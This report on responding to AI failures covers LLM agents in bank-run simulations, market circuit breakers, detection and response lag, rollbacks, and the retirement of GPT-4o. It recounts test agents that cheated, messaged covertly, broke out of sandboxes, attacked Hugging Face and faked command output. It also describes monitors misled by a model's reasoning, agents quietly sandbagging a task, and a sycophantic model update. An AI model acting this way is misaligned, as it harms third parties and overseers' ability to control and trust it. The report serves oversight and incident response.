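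- In crowdfunding, a project can launch once 14 of 15 investors have pledged. If it never launches, they get their money back.

All three can succeed if enough participants cooperate. The researchers tested seven language models, using one model for every role in each run. At first, the agents could not communicate and saw only overall financial results, one round late. Each agent gave a probability for each possible action, and the simulation picked one at random according to those probabilities.

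The researchers then added one of three rules. Under the first, the bank, borrower or founder could offer to pay participants for a binding promise to stay. Under the second, it could ask for an unpaid promise, which participants could withdraw with one round's notice. Under the third, participants could form their own coalition, whose members promised to stay and could see one another's positions. Joining was always voluntary, but the simulation enforced every promise.

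The table gives the number of failures in 35 runs, five for each model.

| Setting | No rule | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Debt rollover | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In the bank run and debt rollover, paying for promises was less effective than asking for them. Each payment added to what the bank owed, so the bank made few offers. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units of money when paid and 11.9 in coalitions. Payment produced the most crowdfunding launches, but participants and founders together were better off under the two unpaid rules.

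Of the 29 debt failures, 26 occurred before the borrower's first assets paid out. Across the tests of the three rules, runs in which participants committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early promises probably reassured other agents, and Fu and colleagues quote one that gave this as its reason to stay. But agents that already trusted the bank would be more likely both to promise early and to stay, so the promises may not explain the whole difference.

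A model that did well in one setting could do badly in another. DeepSeek survived all five bank runs without any rule and failed all five debt rollovers. Coalitions rescued Claude Sonnet from every bank run, but one GPT model still failed all five with them. An operator that tested only one model in one setting could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Fu and colleagues chose figures that made failure likely unless the agents coordinated, so these failure rates do not predict what would happen at a real bank. When they tried easier conditions with four of the models, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs without a rule. They did not test rate limits or halts, but their binding promises resemble a temporary limit on withdrawals, except that depositors agree to them beforehand.

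*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin, compares two kinds of AI investor that decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. One kind uses Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and the other is a language model that reasons from a written description.

The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough that no one needed to leave. Withdrawing gave them a small, certain return, while staying occasionally gave them nothing. After a few bad results they stopped staying, so they never learned that it usually paid. The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was in the middle range, where the best choice depends on what others do, identical models with the same instructions made different guesses about what the others would do and acted unpredictably.

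This is consistent with FRAIL, which deliberately puts its agents in that middle range. The ECB researchers found that giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund led the models to act alike, but had no effect on the Q-learning investors. A remedy for one kind of AI may therefore do nothing for another. The bulletin suggests that markets may also need circuit breakers (trading halts), but the researchers did not test any.

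### The Flash Crash

The best-known evidence for a very short halt comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. This was a kind of rate limit, but it was tied to trading volume, which rose during the panic. High-speed trading firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about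 200 more than they sold. As volume rose, the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

By 2:45:28, the price of the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and the remaining buy orders were less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling slowed and buyers returned. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on the exchange's behalf that the price rose more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in the next three minutes. The fund's program continued selling until about 2:51, but the price kept rising.

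Meanwhile, a second crisis was developing in individual shares. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price movements. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Accenture's shares fell to one cent within two minutes of New York slowing trading in them, according to the CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that Mary Schapiro, who then headed the SEC, said differences between exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse.

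After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price got no relief, because that trade stood. Traders complained that the rule was unclear, and some said they were less willing to buy during a crash because they didn't know which trades would stand. The possibility that trades will be cancelled can therefore discourage people from buying when buyers are most needed.

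According to the official report, pausing a market can give people time to reassess and programs time to reset. The evidence is a single event with no comparison, so the price might have recovered anyway, but the timing makes the pause a plausible cause of the recovery. The cause of the fall is more contested. The CME Group (2010) replied that the fund's sale was only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that its own market had worked properly, though it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

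### What halts can make worse

People who expect a halt may hurry to act before it. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. Traders had reason to sell immediately after the first halt, because a second would stop them from selling until the next day. Prices might have fallen a long way without the halts, but the thresholds were so close together that traders had very little chance to calm down.

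The American thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%. The market triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020 but never fell 13% on any of them. The wider gap may have helped, although the two markets differ in many other ways. An operator halting its own agents can reduce their incentive to rush by keeping the threshold secret from them, but other companies' agents could work it out from previous halts.

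A halt also needs to last long enough for someone to respond. Five seconds was enough for trading programs in 2010. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, advisers to the American regulators thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short after major news. A person investigating an AI agent will probably need minutes or hours. If trading or other work restarts automatically before they finish, the same failure can continue.

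Rate limits can also obstruct the people repairing the damage. If an attacker steals 50,000 passwords, a security agent that can reset only 100 a minute needs more than eight hours to finish. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warns in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that criminals can study a published security fix to find the weakness it repairs, so companies must install fixes quickly. A strict limit on updates would give attackers more time. But Breeden also cites CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which shows the danger of having no limit.

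One solution is to give defensive actions a higher limit and let a named person raise it further. Resetting passwords and blocking accounts are good candidates because the operator can usually reverse them. Deleting suspicious files is a worse candidate. An attacker who gained control of the security agent would also have its higher limit, so the agent should still be unable to erase anything permanently.

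Halts do not help against a single irreversible event. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of monitoring and intervention while agents are running changes the probability of such an event. The proof assumes that the event's timing does not depend on what the monitor does, so it applies to a halt that waits for the first sign of harm but not to an approval step that holds back a dangerous action. When the damage consists of many separate losses, a halt can still save whatever the agent has not reached, such as the other 47,500 files in the earlier example.

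Breeden raises, as a question for research, whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on simulations that might help answer it. Breeden says trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so there may be time to test halts before markets depend on them.

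### Where the comparison with markets fails

An exchange can pause trading in a contract because every trade passes through its computers. AI agents act through millions of websites, email accounts and company systems, and no one controls all of those systems. A developer that runs a model on its own servers comes closest to having an exchange's power, since it can cut off every agent that uses the model, but this would also interrupt useful or urgent work. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off agents that run on other people's copies. If only one email company blocks a faulty agent, the agent may send its messages through another, much as orders for Accenture's shares moved to other exchanges.

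Exchanges can also agree on what to measure, because they all see the same price and a 5% fall means the same thing to each of them. Wrong medical advice and leaked documents have no equivalent measure, so an operator has to use substitutes such as the number of messages or deletions. These counts may look normal even when the messages or deletions themselves are harmful.

Cancelling a trade is easier than reversing most of what an agent does. The exchanges had a complete record of who bought what, and rules that bound both buyer and seller. The clinic had no authority over the strangers who received its patients' diagnoses.

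Banks facing a run have help that AI agents lack. A central bank can lend to a bank that is sound but short of cash, and deposit insurance gives customers less reason to withdraw before everyone else. Spare servers can help in a similar way when agents overload a booking service, because the agents stop repeating their requests once they get answers. But a loan works because money is interchangeable, and no lender can replace the only copy of a company's records. Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services after a cyberattack, as in a programme Ukraine launched in 2022. Customers could then keep using their money while the damaged bank rebuilt its systems, provided the attack had not disabled both.

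## Shortening the time between a failure and the response

An automatic halt responds only to a quantity that somebody chose to measure. Any other failure continues until a person notices it, works out what it is and stops the system. This delay has four parts:

1. From the start of the failure until a signal of it exists, such as an alert, a complaint or a line in a log.
2. Until a person sees the signal.
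3. Until someone understands what it means.
4. Until someone with the authority to stop the system does so.

The detection lag, L, ends when someone able to act understands the signal. The response time, R, covers the wait for a decision and the time the stop takes to work. At the telephone company, complaints took two hours to arrive, and nobody understood them for another two. An operator needs to know which part took longest, because extra monitoring helps little if staff already ignore their alerts.

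### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline. It was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from everything else. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible.

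Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages and eventually attacked Hugging Face to get material that might help them. Other agents had begun leaving such notes two months earlier, during training.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | 14 |
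| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the run continue | 46 |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy use makes the shared store crash | 53 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the store offline | 54 |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild their message board | 57 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy data | 60–62 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | 68 |
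| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and contains them | 69 |

Containment came 69 days after the first message. About 14 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the messages, 32 more before the June alert, and another 23 before containment. The agents started copying Hugging Face's data on day 60, and that could not be undone. If the staff who investigated the alert on day 46 had stopped the agents permanently, they would have acted two weeks before the copying began.

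On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a clean copy and blocked the flaw that had given agents control of it. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. They let the paused tests resume, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

The total also depends on which event counts as the start of the failure. Containment took nine days from the break-in. Counting from May is more useful for judging the response, because agents were already reaching the internet without permission that month and OpenAI still had time to prevent the break-in.

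Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

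The review also shows that OpenAI did not end the break-in. At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

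Much of the damage to the computers was reversible. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that held their messages, and began rebuilding the affected servers. Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials. An agent had also altered some of Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live service.

Replacing a stolen password makes the old one useless, but nobody could recall the private data that agents had copied. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, a 731 MB private file from a user's account and parts of other private datasets. They put some of this data in public areas of Hugging Face's site, where outsiders may have found it.

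The review covers almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the account of who saw which warning, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

### Until a signal exists

OpenAI was already monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, but mainly in models its staff used for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and testing, and says the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI revised the system after learning what these agents had done. Still, the agents discussed their plans so openly that a fairly simple monitor could have detected them.

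An operator cannot count on agents to report one another. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. In several security tests in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because a partner's test environment had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic later tested its monitors against the three incidents it had studied most closely. A new monitor that reviews reasoning after the fact would have missed the most worrying one, because it was misled by the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. Models also increasingly recognise when they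 are being tested and, as Anthropic notes, may then behave differently, so real use still needs monitoring even when test results are good.

A broken monitor raises no alerts, which can be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a filter that did not run on one of Anthropic's services for eleven months. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report of that August, explains that a single switch had turned off both the filter and its log. A later search of the saved conversations found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. The commentary recommends separating the switches and regularly sending each filter a request it should catch, so that a missing alert reveals a broken filter.

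Tripwires can help detect failures where ordinary monitoring is weak. An operator might leave a fake password in a file that no agent has reason to open, and raise an alert if anyone tries to use it. Such alerts are rarely false, but the tripwire detects only agents that find the password and try to use it.

Some failures give no obvious signal because the finished work looks right. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. Agents that made a mistake solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never detected the error. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

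An agent could solve a task and still do serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues also count any solved task as a recovery, so their 30.5% figure doesn't measure whether the agent repaired other damage.

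Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake in each run. The best scores were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer tasks. A much smaller model trained for this purpose did better, and newer general models may too. Software agents often recovered from mistakes they had not noticed, because the programs they were working on gave them plenty of feedback. An operator can create similar feedback in other work by checking important files or accounts at intervals during a long task, not just the final result.

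### Until someone sees it

In one Anthropic experiment, several Claude agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish the existing ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The automatic scores stayed normal, and staff found out three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report concludes that people should regularly read randomly chosen raw records as well as scores and summaries.

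A review of a small sample of records will usually miss a rare failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. A letter to Anthropic from US congressman Greg Casar points out that one break-in from April went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

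Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later realised that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January, more than six months earlier. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An operator could follow the same two steps every day, running a simple filter on every transcript and then reviewing the flagged ones more carefully.

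A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May, 46 days before the break-in, but word of it had not reached the leaders handling the July outage. At Knight Capital, 97 warning emails went to staff who had no reason to treat them as alerts. Each type of alert should therefore have a named recipient, and any alert that person does not acknowledge within a set time should go to someone else.

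### Until someone understands it

The responders on 27 June traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, another group of responders investigated the crash and concentrated on the software flaw. With a single record of everything odd about the shared store, they could have seen the reports from May and June, and might then have asked why agents kept misusing it, as well as how.

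Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and exchanging technical traces, such as server names and stolen credentials, helped them identify the cause the same day.

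Drops in quality can be harder to recognise because their signs are faint. On 5 August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Some users complained that answers had become worse, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.

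Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic exposed more requests to the first bug. In the worst hour, on 31 August, that bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. It completed the fixes on 18 September, 44 days after the first bug appeared.

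Anthropic explained that each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause (InfoQ, 2025). The company also said that its tests had missed the problem and its privacy rules had slowed diagnosis, in passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Those rules protect customers, so an operator should not simply drop them, but it could make reporting easier and ask users who complain for permission to read the conversation.

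OpenAI's staff underrated a few alarming signals, whereas Anthropic's staff had many weak signals that looked like noise. More alerts would probably not have helped Anthropic much, but it might have helped to send the same test questions to every group of servers each hour and look for a group whose answers were worse than the others'. The questions would have had to resemble real use closely, since the existing tests had missed the bugs.

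The first explanation for a failure may also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic described the Claude break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Responders can pause a system without settling such questions, but they may need to settle them before restarting it.

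### Until someone with authority acts

OpenAI received the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Meeting these limits on 19 July would have meant a pause by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents began reading the secrets. The company is also building software that automatically ends a test when nobody answers the alert.

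This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It might have changed the decision on 27 June, when responders knew the activity was real and let it go on. But an hour is too long when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so fast actions need limits or approval beforehand.

Pausing whenever there is doubt means pausing for many false alarms. Suppose a pause costs C, and stopping a real incident early prevents a loss of D. If the probability that an alarm is real is p, then pausing is worthwhile when:

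p × D > C, or p > C ÷ D

If a pause costs $5,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real failure is above 0.5%. The operator would break even if 199 of every 200 alarms were false. The cost of a pause should include any harm to people who depend on the system, so the threshold would be higher for an agent that dispatches ambulances than for a laboratory test.

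This sum leaves out how false alarms affect the people who check them. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks a day, and one is dangerous. Its monitor catches that one and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so staff receive about 101 alarms. Each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real, which is above the 0.5% threshold and justifies a pause. But checking each one for 30 minutes takes about 50 hours of work a day, and tired staff will start dismissing alarms unread. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left some of those environments in use for longer.

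The company can avoid much of this work by letting software pause a single task as the first response. Pausing one task disrupts little and can usually be undone, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Stopping every task is far more disruptive, so a person should usually make that decision unless nobody answers. Anthropic's new monitor for security tests, for example, blocks the suspicious action, ends that task and alerts a human. The operator can then check a random sample of dismissed alarms to see whether staff are dismissing real ones.

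### An incident plan

The clinic whose agent emailed diagnoses to strangers could fit its plan on one page. It would put the practice manager in charge, with a deputy for evenings and holidays. Either could stop the agent without asking anyone, and neither would face blame for a false alarm. The plan should also say who may restart the agent and what evidence they need. OpenAI's new plan will define who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

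The staff should rehearse stopping the agent. Every few months, someone could cut off its access to email without telling colleagues the date beforehand, and time how long it takes for messages to stop leaving. That gives the clinic a measured value of R. A large company also needs a list of every running copy. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model family responsible for most of the attack, but six days later they found another copy running.

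Staff must keep logs where the agent cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which agents had faked the output of a command. The examples they found were small, obvious tests. Agents also tried to alter past records, apparently without reaching the master copies. Staff should save the logs before repairing anything, since a repair can destroy the evidence. OpenAI preserved the contents of its shared store on 5 July before replacing it. The email provider's own record of each message and attachment would show the clinic which patients to contact.

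The plan should list outside contacts too, including the people a failure could harm, suppliers, other companies whose systems the agent can reach, and the relevant authorities. The first message can be short and incomplete. Patients can't take precautions against a disclosure they don't know about, and a supplier may be able to block an agent the operator has lost control of.

### Reporting deadlines

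The table gives the main deadlines in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days for most serious incidents; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
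| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Few providers of listed high-risk systems are likely to file such reports before their postponed duties begin in December 2027. Both laws are new and legislators may amend them again, so an incident plan should name someone to check the deadlines regularly.

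The deadlines in the code of practice, Article 73 and SB 53 start only when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, one day after linking it to its agents. That was within even a two-day limit, although 70 days had passed since the first message.

SB 53 may not have required a report of the break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents' behaviour counted as this kind of deception. An operator that reports only when the law requires it might therefore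 never warn the company whose data its agents have copied.

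## Returning to an earlier model, or to working without one

An operator that stops a faulty system needs something to put in its place. It can roll back the model or its configuration to an earlier version, or it can have people do the work without AI. Either option can disappear while nobody is using it, because operators delete old models and staff get out of practice.

### What a rollback needs

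The telephone company whose billing model added wrong charges could restore the previous version partly because it had kept the old weights, but it also needed the old configuration. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists what determines an agent's behaviour besides the model: its prompts, memory and tools, the software that coordinates its steps, and the rules that limit it.

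A mistake in any of these can cause a failure even if the weights stay the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings and accidentally reduced it on a third. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it corrected the mistake on 4 February. An operator should save all the parts together under one version number, because old weights may never have been tested with a new prompt.

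The old version must also be able to read what the new one has written. Suppose the updated billing model stored discounts in a new format. The old model might ignore them and overcharge people again, so the company should store both formats until it is sure it won't go back. Memory can also carry the failure over to the restored model. If the faulty model wrote "customer accepted the new charge" in thousands of accounts, the restored model would read those notes and treat the charges as valid.

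Computing capacity is easy to overlook. If the old model needed 40 servers and the new one needs 20, the company may give up the other 20 to save money. The old model could then handle only half the calls until the company found more servers.

A rollback works only if someone has tested the switch between versions under a realistic load and the people using the system can return too. If customers have connected their own software to a feature that only the new version offers, a rollback will break that software. The company could withhold such features for the first few weeks.

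Many operators rent a model, so their supplier decides how long old versions remain available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. Versions that customers have tuned on their own data disappear with the model they came from. OpenAI will shut down the last listed general-purpose versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Eight days earlier, it will stop existing customers from tuning new models through its self-service system, so a business that waits until the last week to replace its tuned GPT-4o will be too late to tune another model there.

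### The rollback itself

At the telephone company, the engineers could have followed these steps once they had traced the charges to the update:

1. Block the model from changing accounts and send billing questions to staff. This takes minutes and gives the engineers time to work carefully.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the faulty version, so that they can study the fault later.
3. Choose an earlier version and run it on 200 of the morning's accounts to check that the wrong charge has gone.
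4. Restore its weights, prompts and settings together, but keep any security fixes made since.
5. Switch 5% of calls to the restored version, watch the results, and then switch the rest.
6. Check that every server is running the restored version and behaving correctly, and stop automatic updates from reinstalling the faulty one. Knight Capital's engineers skipped this kind of check when they removed working code from seven servers and made their losses worse.
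7. Find every charge and note that the faulty model added, then correct them.

The third step can be difficult because the previous version may have the same fault. If the company updates its model every two weeks and a fault takes twelve weeks to appear, the last sound version is seven versions back. An operator should therefore keep old versions for at least the longest time a fault is likely to go undetected.

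Some faults build up over several updates. Lonkar warns that a series of apparent improvements can hide a decline from an earlier baseline. If each of ten updates lowers a model's accuracy by one percentage point, and testers compare each version only with the one before, they may dismiss every drop as noise and miss the ten-point total loss. Comparing each new version with one fixed reference version would reveal the decline. The reference version is also a good one to roll back to, since the testers know it well.

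### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, five days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honesty. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

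OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an honest one. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

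The update also generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour before launch, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over their doubts and released the update. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A larger user trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

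The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began the full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that the old version reached free users first and paying users later on Tuesday. Changing the instructions was a sensible first step because it could take effect before the slower, more complete rollback.

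OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. In June it rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

The April rollback could not reverse anything people had done on the model's encouragement. Someone who had quit a job on impulse that weekend would still have been out of work on Tuesday. OpenAI did not estimate how many people had acted on such advice.

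### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Few people can have become attached to an update that lasted five days, but GPT-4o itself had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

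People protested within hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. In the same statement, quoted by Willison, he said that a component that chooses between versions of GPT-5 had broken on launch day and made the new model seem "way dumber". Some early complaints may have been about this temporary fault. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

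Returning to the old model was technically easy, since OpenAI still had the weights and was serving GPT-4o to other companies. The difficulty was that many people did not accept GPT-5 as a replacement. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an attachment to it. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst of the protest, although the study measured only an association.

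Wu examined 61,846 posts from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it and 28% said no other model was an equal replacement. Only about 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about switching to something else. Both studies collected posts with the protest's hashtag, so they cannot show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's other users.

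OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving about two weeks' notice. It said newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Among 500 million users, 0.1% would still be 500,000 people. Petitioners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

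This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside the company's San Francisco office. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition.

OpenAI is also shutting down the versions that developers use. It scheduled the oldest for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and the last two, from August and November 2024, will follow in January. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered developers a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT used in 2025. They could reach it only under a name that always pointed to the latest version, and OpenAI removed that name in February, so nobody outside the company can now return to that version. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the version's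 weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to 量子位. Publishing the weights would be irreversible, but if OpenAI keeps them, it can still decide later whether to publish them.

Attachment like this could make it harder to withdraw a model that is doing harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. In August 2025, the protest led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, even though the company had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with the older model.

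An operator retiring an outdated model can announce the removal months ahead and let people use both versions in the meantime. With a dangerous model, a long notice period prolongs the harm, so the operator may have to remove it at once and help people afterwards. The operator can prepare for this by letting people export their conversations and telling them from the start that any version may be withdrawn.

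### Ending the cause and repairing the effects

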